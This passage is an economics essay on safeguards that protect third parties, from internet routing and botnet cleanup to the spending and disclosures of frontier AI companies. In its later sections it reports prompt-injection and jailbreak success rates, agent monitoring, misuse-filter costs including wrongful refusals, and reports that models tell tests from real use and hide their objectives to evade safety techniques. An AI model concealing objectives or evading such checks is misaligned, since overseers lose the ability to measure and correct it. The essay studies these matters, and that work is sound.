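This comparison exaggerates the difference. The method can use many more servers to detect missing inbound filters than to confirm that filters are present, so its results are skewed toward missing filters. But Spoofer, which doesn't have this bias, also found inbound filtering to be much rarer.

One likely reason is that operators know less about the inbound problem. For over 20 years, campaigns have urged them to filter outgoing traffic, because this stops the large attacks that make the news. Private emails from the Spoofer team also seemed to help with inbound gaps, since once the emails stopped, repairs fell to about one per month. But there were only 87 inbound repairs in total and no control group, and repairs later rose again for no known reason.

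### Benefit, knowledge, cost and staff

The trial by Lone and colleagues included a survey asking operators why they didn't filter outgoing traffic. Only 32 replied, fewer than 2% of those contacted, so the percentages are rough. Nine in ten already knew their network lacked the filter. Lack of technical knowledge and lack of time each made up 30% of the reasons they gave. Another 18% were fear of outages or poor performance, and 12% were technical obstacles, such as customers who connect through several providers.

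Most of these operators were aware of the problem, but many didn't know how to solve it. The explanation "lack of time" is harder to interpret. One operator wrote that he would return to address filtering after finishing another security project. He may well have been short of staff, but which job had to wait also depends on what the company gets out of each. If the company hired another engineer, it would not necessarily assign that person to a filter that protects people outside the company.

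In *SAVing the Internet* (2020), Lone, Korczyński and colleagues offer better evidence on cost and money. They studied 250 internet providers in 61 countries, all with at least one known gap in filtering, and asked what explained the share of each provider's addresses that lacked a filter. Larger and more complex networks generally had larger gaps. Revenue and prices made no measurable difference, although these figures were missing for 68 providers. If a lack of money for staff were the main obstacle, richer providers should have done better.

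Operators' general attitude to security also seems to matter. Signing internet routes is a separate security measure, and providers that had signed at least one of their routes had gaps more than a quarter smaller than those of otherwise similar providers that had signed none.

These results suggest that cost matters so much because the private benefit is so small. Suppose filtering costs a simple network 2 and a complex one 20. If each operator gained 100 from it, both would filter. If each gained only 3, only the simple network would. Training or easier-to-use equipment could therefore increase filtering even if the private benefit stayed the same. Luckie and colleagues propose that router manufacturers switch the filter on by default, so that networks filter unless their operators turn it off.

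### Signing routes and rejecting false ones

The internet consists of more than 60,000 networks that announce to each other which addresses they can reach. The system they use does not check these announcements, so one network can announce another's addresses, by mistake or to intercept traffic. To defend against this, the holder of a group of addresses must sign a public record of which network may announce them, and other networks must reject announcements that don't match the record.

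Signing mainly protects the signer, but only if other networks reject false routes. Rejecting them also protects the rejecting network's own customers, whose data might otherwise go to the wrong place. The benefit is therefore more evenly divided than with address filtering.

Signing routes is much more common than rejecting false ones. APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, reports in *Routing security in APAC* (2026) that 60.3% of routes in IPv4, the older and still widely used address system, matched a signed record in February 2026, about six percentage points more than a year earlier. Only 26.6% of APNIC's measurement points were protected against false routes. These percentages count different things, but other measurements also show that few networks reject false routes. *RScope* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured 21,827 networks and found that 1,127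 (5%) rejected false routes themselves. Another 1,815 (8%) were protected only because a network they connect through did so. Earlier estimates of how many networks reject false routes, reviewed in *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (2026), range from several hundred to over three thousand.

This order fits the prediction about private benefit, but risk could also explain it. APNIC reports that operators sign first because it is safe and easy, and put off rejecting routes because they worry about losing legitimate traffic. The worry is reasonable, since many routes marked invalid are the result of paperwork errors. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 3,838 groups of addresses with invalid routes in the newer IPv6 system in *Beyond the Next Hop*. For two thirds of them, the same network had also announced a broader route that was not invalid, so rejecting the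 invalid route would leave the destination reachable, though perhaps by a slower path. Where there is no alternative, customers lose the connection and are likely to blame their own provider.

An operator that rejects false routes also can't be sure of full protection, because it may pass data to another network that accepts them. As in Kunreuther and Heal's model of interdependent security, an operator gets less from its own investment when other companies are careless.

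Large operators have more reason to take the risk because they have more customers to protect. Their decisions also protect many smaller networks. When Comcast, a large American internet provider, rejected a test route set up by Li and colleagues, 94 networks lost it at the same moment. Kentik, a network-monitoring company, finds that invalid routes rarely spread beyond a third of the internet because so many major networks reject them. Many more networks are therefore protected than the small number that reject routes themselves. The protection is still far from complete. Even if 60% of networks rejected false routes, an attacker who announced a small part of somebody else's addresses would succeed 40% of the time.

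Regional differences in adoption are also hard to explain by private benefit alone. About 92% of IPv4 routes in South East Asia have a valid signature, compared with 31% in East Asia, although signing should be about equally useful in both. In Indonesia the share rose from just over 60% to about 91% within a year. Adoption can evidently change quickly when local registries help or a few large operators decide to act, even if who benefits stays the same.

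### Infected home computers

Criminals often take over large numbers of home computers and use the group, called a *botnet*, to send spam or attack websites. The computers' owners may notice nothing worse than a slow connection, so most of the harm falls on others. Internet providers can identify customers with infected computers and warn them or restrict their connections, but this costs money and may annoy the customers.

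In *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (2010), Michel van Eeten, Johannes Bauer and colleagues traced the computers that sent messages to a spam trap, a set of email addresses with no legitimate use. About half of the infected machines worldwide belonged to customers of 50 internet providers, most of them large, well-known companies. A regulator or an industry agreement could therefore affect much of the problem by reaching only a few dozen companies.

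The number of infected customers could differ by as much as a factor of a hundred between providers of similar size. These providers face similar costs and receive little of the benefit from cleaning up infections, so their small share of the benefit doesn't determine how much each of them does. Infections also tended to be less common in countries whose regulators took part in international cooperation against spam. That may show that pressure from regulators works, but these countries may also have more careful users or better-run networks.

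More recent data show a similar concentration. Among the 250 providers that Lone and colleagues studied in 2020, the typical one had about 4,300 infected machines sending spam on an average day, and the largest had about 1.1 million, roughly 15% of the total. These figures are not adjusted for each provider's number of customers, so they are better evidence of where the infected machines are than of which providers are careless.

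Providers have one private reason to act against spam. If many computers on a provider's network send it, other companies may block all email from that provider, including legitimate messages. Outsiders can therefore make the provider bear some of the harm, but this may not work for infected machines that attack websites without sending spam.

Internet providers can get many customers to fix security problems that threaten others. Cetin and colleagues (2019) studied a provider that restricted the connections of customers whose devices attackers could use against others. About 87% of these customers fixed the problem, although it posed no risk to them and they could easily have ended the restriction without fixing it. Yet American providers have resisted even weak outside pressure to act. An advisory group to the Federal Communications Commission drew up a voluntary anti-botnet code in 2012.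 When the commission asked providers to state publicly whether they would follow it, they refused, so no one could assess whether the code worked.

The 2016 Mirai botnet consisted of webcams and other connected devices, many of which still had their factory passwords. It disrupted large parts of the internet in North America. *Understanding Cyber Market Failures* (Healey, Kaplan and McNeill, 2025) uses Mirai as an example of an externality because it harmed people besides the buyers of the devices. The paper treats buyers' inability to tell a secure device from an insecure one as a separate problem. A security label could help buyers tell the difference, but it would do little for Mirai's victims unless buyers were willing to pay to protect strangers.

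### Who repairs the flaws that AI finds

To close a security flaw in software, someone has to find it, the software's maintainer has to repair it, and users have to install the repair. This benefits everyone an attacker could have harmed through the flaw, including people who have never used the software.

AI has made finding flaws much easier. Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws its models have found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in November 2026 and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, so about 4% of the combined total were marked as fixed.

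That 4% counts only the repairs recorded so far, and the final rate could be much higher. Maintainers need time to check a report and to write and test a repair, and the ledger may not show a repair immediately. Some reports may also turn out to describe harmless flaws. A better measure would be the share of serious flaws reported in one month that maintainers had repaired three months later.

Even so, the backlog shows that finding flaws and repairing them can fall to different parties. Anthropic pays for the search and gets publicity and a demonstration of what its models can do. The maintainers provide the resources for repairs, usually their time. If each of the 4,866 outstanding reports took one working day, one person would need more than 19 years to clear them. Many maintainers of *open-source* software, which anyone can use and modify for free, are volunteers. They may care a great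 deal about security but lack the time, and the companies that rely on their work often pay them nothing. In this case the shortage of staff is partly a result of the low private benefit.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, makes manufacturers responsible for more of this work. It covers most connected hardware and software sold in the EU, wherever the manufacturer is located. Its requirements take effect in stages:

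| Date | What manufacturers must do |
|---|---|
| From 11 September 2026 | Warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products |
| From 11 December 2027 | Sell products without known exploitable flaws, set them up securely by default and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years |

The reporting duty also covers products that were already on the market. A manufacturer that breaks the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

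The threat of a fine gives manufacturers a financial reason to prevent harm to people who never bought their products, such as many botnet victims. American consumer law has been less useful for this. The Federal Trade Commission sued the router and camera maker D-Link over poor security in 2017, but a judge rejected its claim of unfair practices because the agency had not shown enough harm to consumers.

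The Act exempts volunteers who publish open-source software outside any business. But a company that builds such software into a product it sells must deal with flaws in that software and share any repair it writes with the software's maintainer. Companies will therefore have a legal duty to fix some flaws like those in Anthropic's ledger, but only in products sold in the EU.

The requirement for secure default settings could also lead router manufacturers to switch on address filtering, as Luckie and colleagues suggested, depending on how regulators and technical standards define "secure". The reporting duty has been in force for less than three months and the other main duties do not apply for another year, so there is no good evidence yet on whether the Act makes manufacturers repair flaws faster.

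## Surveys and choice experiments on paying for safety

Surveys can show whether people approve of safety features that protect strangers, but respondents don't have to pay for the features they approve of. They don't have to pay the price they name either, so they tend to name a higher one than they would really pay. Economists call the difference *hypothetical bias*.

Some surveys ask people how much they would pay for something (*contingent valuation*). In a *choice experiment*, people choose between products that differ in price and features, and researchers use those choices to estimate how much people would pay for each feature. Both methods usually involve imaginary purchases.

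Researchers can reduce hypothetical bias by making people act on their answers. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised AI models, participants stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI assistants. The researchers then picked one assistant at random and sold it at cost price to anyone who had bid at least that much. The best bid was therefore what the subscription was worth to the participant. For someone who valued it at £4, a bid of £6 could mean paying £5 for it, and a bid of £2 could mean missing it at £3.

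### Cars that would sacrifice their passengers

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys of Americans about self-driving cars that must choose whom to kill, a case in which protecting the buyer conflicts with protecting others. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for the car to kill its one passenger than ten pedestrians. In the second, with 451 people, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

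People were much less keen to own a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more people. In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with a colleague or relative and rated how likely they were to buy different cars, on a scale up to 100. The median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them to save 10 or 20 pedestrians, and 50 for a car that would always protect them. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among different ways of programming a car. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but 33 as a car to buy.

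A law could stop people from leaving the sacrifice to others, but most respondents didn't want one. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the law could lead to more deaths if it delayed the spread of cars that crash less often.

The dilemma is not very realistic, because the surveys specify exactly who will die, whereas a real car has to act on probabilities. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) points out that respondents who imagined themselves alone in the car slightly preferred the car that minimises deaths, and that most cars carry only the driver. That weakens the result, but people who sometimes drive their children may choose a car with those trips in mind.

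Behaviour in a simulator fits the moral judgments better than the buying intentions. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) had people drive a virtual car and included a situation in which they could sacrifice themselves. Participants generally spared as many people as possible. But a virtual death does the driver no harm, so their choices are closer to a measure of approval than of willingness to pay.

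The surveys also described an extreme sacrifice, in which the car kills its passenger to save ten pedestrians. Pedestrian AEB costs the buyer some money but doesn't reduce their own protection. Someone who refuses to die for strangers might still pay $20 to have their car brake for pedestrians. Most AI safeguards are more like AEB, since they cost users money, take up their time or occasionally cause an unnecessary refusal.

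### Security labels for connected devices

Blythe, Johnson and Manning (2020), in *What is security worth to consumers?*, asked 971 British adults how much more they would pay for a device with better security. Each person considered one device:

| Device | Usual price | Average extra amount | Extra as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart TV | £500 | £69 | 14% |
| Thermostat | £180 | £50 | 28% |
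| Smart watch | £230 | £73 | 32% |
| Security camera | £160 | £64 | 40% |
| Wi-Fi router | £40 | £25 | 63% |

These premiums are large, but they are hypothetical and depended only weakly on how much security people would get. Half of the respondents considered a 50% reduction in security incidents and the other half a 90% reduction. The larger reduction prevents 1.8 times as many incidents, but the difference in what people offered was not statistically significant. The sample may have been too small to detect a difference, or people may have found the percentages hard to interpret without knowing the initial risk. If real buyers behave the same way, a manufacturer can charge for good security but gains little by improving it further.

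In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues tried to make the choice feel real by telling 180 Americans that they would receive a discount coupon for a new $60 device and that their answers would determine which coupon they got. Participants might choose between a $35 coupon for a speaker without security updates and a $20 coupon for the same speaker with automatic updates. Choosing the second meant giving up $15 for the updates. The device did not exist, and the researchers paid everyone $10 and explained the deception afterwards.

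In the second part of the study, 50 of the participants compared whole labels. They would pay about $38 more, or 64% of the price of the device, for a speaker with the most protective label than for one with the least protective label. They would probably pay less than that in a shop, because the speakers in the study differed only in security and privacy, and the researchers kept only participants who wanted such a device and understood every item on the label.

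Participants valued a speaker with no security information about $23 more than one with the least protective label, because some assumed the unlabeled speaker was about as safe as other devices. A manufacturer with poor security therefore does better by publishing nothing, which is a good argument for making labels compulsory.

Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2024), in *IoT Market Dynamics*, studied real purchases by matching a Dutch consumer association's security and privacy ratings with a large online shop's sales from 2019 to 2023. A device rated 1.5 points higher on the ten-point scale sold about 56% more, after allowing for price and some other differences. The relationship was weaker at higher prices.

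This result doesn't show 56% more demand for security. Customers' own ratings of the devices showed no correlation with the experts' security ratings, so many buyers may not have known which devices were secure. Well-known brands might have both better security and higher sales. Vetrivel and colleagues don't claim that security caused the extra sales.

None of these three studies measures what buyers would pay to protect other people. Blythe and colleagues asked only about incidents "you experience" and suggested that later research ask about crime against the rest of society. Emami-Naeini and colleagues described every feature as protecting the buyer.

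Some features protect both the buyer and other people. Participants in the coupon study valued automatic updates at about $12 compared with no updates, and updates also help keep a device out of a botnet. A buyer who cares only about their own data may therefore pay for some protection for strangers, as buyers of top-rated cars do when the rating includes a pedestrian test.

### What AI users will pay for

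Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, ran a choice experiment with 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Each made six choices between two imaginary subscriptions, with the option of taking neither. An extra dollar a month made people about one percentage point less likely to choose a plan, while a promise that no human would review their conversations made them 11.6 points more likely. Comparing such effects gives a price for each feature:

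| Feature | Value per month |
|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 |

In Zou's study, more than 80% of users were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Part of the reason may be that roughly 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Those who knew used more privacy tools, such as temporary chats. Zou works for a company, Profound, but published the method in detail. The study's main weakness is that participants didn't have to buy the plan they chose.

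Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, gave 610 participants a choice with small amounts of real money at stake, counted in coins worth two cents each. Participants could let an AI system personalise a purchase, which earned them 35 coins instead of 20, but the system might leak their data to a seller, who would then raise a later price by 30 coins.

When participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, about half used the AI, the same share as when the later cost came from a lottery unrelated to their data. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, the share who used it was 56% in the lottery version but 34% when the leak would expose their age, gender and income. Some people therefore gave up real money to avoid a privacy risk they couldn't judge.

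Participants also bid for a label that would guarantee no leak in a second round. The label was worth at most 15 coins in money, because anyone could avoid the risk by forgoing the AI and its extra 15 coins. The average bid was 17.7 coins among people who had used the AI and 13.6 among those who had not. Erlei and colleagues interpret these bids as strong demand for transparency.

The bids are weaker evidence of concern about privacy than they seem. Participants could bid anything from 0 to 30, so random bids would also have averaged 15. Bids were about as high in the lottery version, where there was no leak to prevent. Better evidence is that people raised their bids by about 3 coins after learning that their data had leaked, but not after losing the lottery.

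### Safeguards that protect someone else

Privacy and reliability mainly benefit the user. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid real money to use an AI tool on a task that paid $0.50 if they succeeded. They had reason to bid more if they thought the tool was more reliable. A safeguard against helping with a biological weapon would not raise such a bid, and might lower it if the safeguard also made the tool refuse harmless requests.

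The closest evidence on external benefits comes from a choice experiment about personal AI assistants. König, Wurster and Siewert (2021) surveyed more than 1,000 people in Germany for *Consumers Are Willing to Pay a Price for Explainable, But Not for Green AI*. Respondents valued an assistant that could explain its answers, but a small extra cost was enough to cancel this out. They hardly cared about energy efficiency, whose environmental benefit goes almost entirely to others. This is consistent with people paying mainly for their own benefit, but preventing an attack is very different from saving energy, and people may care more about it.

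Inconvenience may matter as much as price. Participants in the coupon study thought multi-factor authentication was safer than a password but were not willing to pay more for it, mainly because it was harder to use. It protected their own device, so users may be even less willing to accept unnecessary refusals from a chatbot when the benefit goes to strangers.

That remains a guess, because neither Zou nor Erlei and colleagues offered participants a safeguard that protects outsiders. They also didn't test how much slower an AI model could be, or how many more harmless requests it could refuse, before users switched to a less safe one. Both studied individuals, although businesses often choose and pay for AI. Zou found that individuals buy only 28% of the paid Copilot plans they use, while employers and schools provide the rest. An employer might pay for safeguards that its staff dislike,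 for example to avoid being sued.

An experiment could measure these preferences directly by offering real subscriptions, as in *PRISM-X*, to two versions of the same assistant. One would have stronger protection against misuse but refuse one harmless request in 200. Some participants would learn that the protection prevents fraud against themselves, and others that it prevents the same amount of fraud against strangers. The difference between the two groups' bids would show how much less people pay when someone else benefits. Repeating the experiment with managers who buy AI for companies would show whether businesses differ.

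### Why worried people may vote instead of paying

Public concern about AI is widespread. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults by the research centre AP-NORC. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

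People can hold these views and still buy the cheapest AI model. Suppose 1,000 people use an AI service, and a safer version costs each user $5 more a month. Each person who switches prevents $20 of harm a month, spread evenly over all 1,000 users. Someone who switches alone pays $5 for 2 cents of protection. If a law makes everyone switch, each person pays $5 and gets $20 of protection. A selfish user would therefore vote for the law but not buy the safer version without it. Voting for the law is also less risky than switching alone, because the voter pays only if everyone else must too.

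But concern doesn't always lead to support for a particular law. Most respondents in the self-driving car surveys opposed a law that could have saved more lives, perhaps because they were imagining their own deaths. AP-NORC's question about the speed of AI did not mention higher prices, slower models or more refusals. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to a real political choice by asking people to choose between proposed regulations, some meant to protect people from AI harms and others to promote innovation. But the proposals differ only in purpose, form and whether they are national or international, so the choices can't show how much people would pay for the safer policy.

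Voters who worry about AI also need a party or candidate they trust to handle it. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, more than trusted either the Democrats (23%) or the Republicans (21%). Many also had concerns that AI safeguards would not address, such as protecting American workers, so people who vote for stricter AI policy may not be seeking stronger safeguards.

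## What frontier AI companies spend and disclose

Customers and voters can push for safeguards, but AI developers choose which ones to build. Much of the public information about those choices comes from Anthropic, which had to describe its business in detail in October 2026 before it could sell shares to the public. The evidence is therefore better for Anthropic than for the industry as a whole.

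### Seven kinds of safeguard

| Safeguard | Who gains most | Who pays | How the gain returns to the developer | Documented investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Paying users | Developer, and businesses that add their own checks | Sales | No separate figure |
| Resistance to malicious instructions hidden in content | Users whose accounts an AI agent can reach | Developer, and users who must confirm more actions | Sales of agents | Test results before and after, but no costs |
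| Protection of model weights | Developer, and possible victims of a stolen model | Developer | Keeps its main asset from rivals | More than 100 security controls at Anthropic |
| Self-harm safeguards | Users at risk and their families | Developer | Fewer lawsuits, less bad publicity | More than 170 experts advised OpenAI |
| Biological and cyber misuse filters | Bystanders | Developer, and users who get wrongful refusals | Little, mainly avoided scandal and regulation | About 24% extra computation in 2025, about 1% in 2026 |
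| Monitoring of agents | Developer, customers and owners of outside systems | Developer | Fewer failures in its own work | More than a billion decisions checked in a month |
| Published safety research | Everyone, including rivals | Developer | Recruitment, reputation, better products | Part of the 6% of research computing power that went to safety |

Reliability is close to ordinary product quality. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports a survey of 820 decision-makers in the first half of 2026. Asked about obstacles to adopting generative AI, 55% named reliability and *hallucinations* (false statements a model presents as fact), and 53% named privacy and security. A developer's spending on reliability is hard to isolate, because most work that makes a model more reliable also improves it in other ways.

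Hidden instructions (prompt injection) are a particular problem for agents that read web pages or email. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), Anthropic reported that new defences had cut the success rate of such attacks in its own tests from 23.6% to 11.2%. It began the pilot with only 1,000 users. A few months later, it reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model on a different test. The private benefit of such defences is large, because a business has good reason not to give an agent access to its accounts if one hostile page in nine can take the agent over.

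Securing a model's weights prevents both a private loss and a mostly external one. A rival that stole the weights would get for free what the developer paid a great deal to create, and a criminal who stole them could run the model without its filters. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If the weights take up one terabyte, a thief with a 10-gigabit connection could copy them in about 13 minutes. A limit of 10 megabits per second would stretch that to about nine days, giving the company more time to notice.

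Self-harm safeguards protect users who may not be looking for protection when they choose a chatbot. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. More than 170 mental-health experts helped OpenAI change the model's behaviour, and the company judged that unsatisfactory answers fell by 65 to 80%. Two months before publication, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide had sued OpenAI. Avoiding such lawsuits is a clear private benefit to the company, although it had begun consulting doctors before this one was filed.

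Anthropic has its own reasons to monitor agents, because agents write much of its code. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports the company's figures for August 2026. A real-time monitor examined more than a billion decisions by agents and blocked about one in 47,000, or some 21,000. Another system reviews finished work, marks about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and sends the 50 or so most urgent to people.

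Published safety research brings the least direct return. It can attract researchers and improve a company's reputation, but rivals can use it too. For example, Anthropic published both its method for filtering misuse and what the method costs.

### What a misuse filter costs

*Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), describes filters that Anthropic built mainly to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological and similar weapons. One filter reads the user's request and another reads the model's answer as it appears. In an automated test with 10,000 attempts to get past the safeguards, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They required 23.7% more computation and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests.

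A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a system that cut the extra computation to about 1% and refusals of ordinary traffic to about 0.05%, or one request in 2,000. A first check that takes very little computation screens all traffic, using signals the model already produces while answering. Only suspicious exchanges go to a second filter, which takes more computation and reads the request and the answer together.

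Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of what this is worth. Gan reports that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, and that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of computing costs in the first half of the year. Serving them therefore cost up to about $1.5 billion a quarter. If the filters covered all of that traffic, the 2025 version would add about $360 million a quarter and the 2026 version about $15 million. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the company's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion.

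A developer that gets back only a tiny share of the filter's total benefit could still find it worth paying $15 million to avoid a scandal or a stricter law. The price of a safeguard can therefore matter as much as who gains from it, and research that makes safeguards cheaper may do more than appealing to developers' conscience. This calculation leaves out the cost of developing the filters and any sales lost to wrongful refusals.

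Those refusals also affect some users more than others. If 1% of requests concern biology or chemistry and all of the filter's mistakes are among them, an average rate of 0.05% means that the filter wrongly refuses 5% of the requests in those fields. Legitimate users there have a good reason to try another company's model, although the average customer never notices the filter.

### Which safety measures improve with capability

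Some safety improvements may need no separate spending because they come with better models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), an early study, examined this in dozens of language models. It combined each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then checked how closely the model's safety test results followed that score.

Scores on several popular safety tests, including tests of truthfulness and moral judgment, closely tracked how capable a model was. Resistance to attempted misuse was much less related to capability. More capable models tended to be more dangerous on a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. The paper's title refers to presenting ordinary progress in AI as progress in safety.

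These correlations don't prove that any improvement was free. Companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety, in which case capability and safety would rise together.

In a later test, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Andy Zou, Maxwell Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a public competition in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and an agent's resistance had little to do with its size or capability. Anthropic's results for its browser agent show that developers can improve resistance by working on it, but buying a more capable model does not replace that work.

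Greater capability can also make safety harder to measure. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a developer may miss a dangerous capability before release. According to Nolan, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company warned that its ability to measure how well the models follow its intentions "may decline as a result".

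Customer demand and general progress in AI both improve reliability but do little for misuse filters, which therefore depend more on companies deciding to fund them specifically.

### Safety's share of computing power and staff

Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its computing power for research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. This is the best figure for safety spending, but it covers only one company for one week and isn't a share of all Anthropic's computing power. The article also notes that the estimate relies on best-effort labels.

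Safety research probably accounts for closer to 4% of Anthropic's total computing costs. Gan cites an outside estimate that research and development took about 60% of those costs in 2025. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% went to uses other than serving paying customers, including research, internal use and free users. If research and development took 60 to 75% of the total, safety research took 3.6 to 4.5%, or about $200 million to $250 million a quarter. This assumes that the July week was typical and that safety research uses chips of average cost.

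That amount leaves out filters that run while models serve customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a standard disclosure with a separate line for these filters. Its hypothetical example puts filters at 4% of all computing power and research that does not advance capabilities at another 4%. If real filters use a similar share, a figure for research alone would miss about half of the safety spending.

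Computing power may also understate the human effort, because, as Anthropic points out, safety research usually needs less of it than training a frontier model. If, for illustration, a safety researcher uses a quarter as much computing power as other researchers, a 6% share of computing power would correspond to about 20% of research staff. Figures for staff are even scarcer. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term safety of very advanced AI at OpenAI had left. His figures don't show what share of the company's research staff they made up, and other employees may have worked on more immediate safety problems.

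OpenAI made a much larger promise in 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years, to controlling AI systems smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible for that work less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised amount. In a separate 2024 article that Gan cites, Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

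These percentages don't show how far developers are from spending the best amount on safety. A cheap, effective filter may prevent more harm than a large research programme that fails, so a company could spend a smaller share of its budget on safety while its models became safer.

### What outsiders cannot see

Even outside evaluators invited by a company can't publish much of what they learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

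That is a reasonable commercial motive, and possibly a reasonable safety motive. But the redactions prevent readers from checking the conclusions, and METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. Better access would help most if the evaluators could also publish what they found.

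The companies have started to share some technical data. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published data on how well successive models predict text after their first stage of training. Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the same data for his company. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that AI companies rarely share this kind of information. Outsiders can use the data to track capability, but not to learn how much the companies spend on safety.

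Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how much computing power goes to AI research, safety research and customers, with outside auditors checking the reports. Auditors would have to decide what counts as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, might prevent accidents, but it also improves the product. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, expect companies to relabel their work if they gain from doing so, and would therefore count doubtful cases as capability research. An audit that followed this rule would tend to understate safety work, whereas a company's own estimate may overstate it.

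Anthropic's share-offering documents don't show how much it spends on safety. Gan reports that the company assesses its computing power as a single pool, not by type of work. It tells investors that it has delayed releases and initially limited access to some models so that safety measures could keep up. Those delays may have cost more than any safety filter, but Gan gives no amount.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic tells the public little about the risks to everyone else. The filing is weak evidence that Anthropic ignores those risks, because a prospectus is meant to warn investors about their own losses. It does mean that the filing describes harm to outsiders mainly where that harm could also hurt shareholders. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an AI agent's failure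 could hurt them through lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower releases and lost trust among business customers.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most such commitments are voluntary, and some depend on what competitors do.

Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

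In 2023, Anthropic promised in its first policy to pause developing more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Tom's Hardware reports that the company now says it would pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The blog post *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) notes that Anthropic's newer policy describes some future protections as difficult or impossible without collective action. In exchange, the policy adds published risk reports every three to six months. Mowshowitz similarly concludes from the share-offering filing that Anthropic will let evaluators in unilaterally but won't slow down unless others do too.

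These clauses make the most sense for misuse, because a filter prevents less harm if an attacker can get the same help from a rival's unguarded model. They make less sense when each model adds its own danger. Suppose two developers' models each have a 1% chance of escaping human control, and the rival's chance then rises to 5%. The first developer can still remove almost one percentage point of risk by making its own model safe. Its safeguards would still work, so its reason to relax them would be fear of falling behind, as in the racing models.

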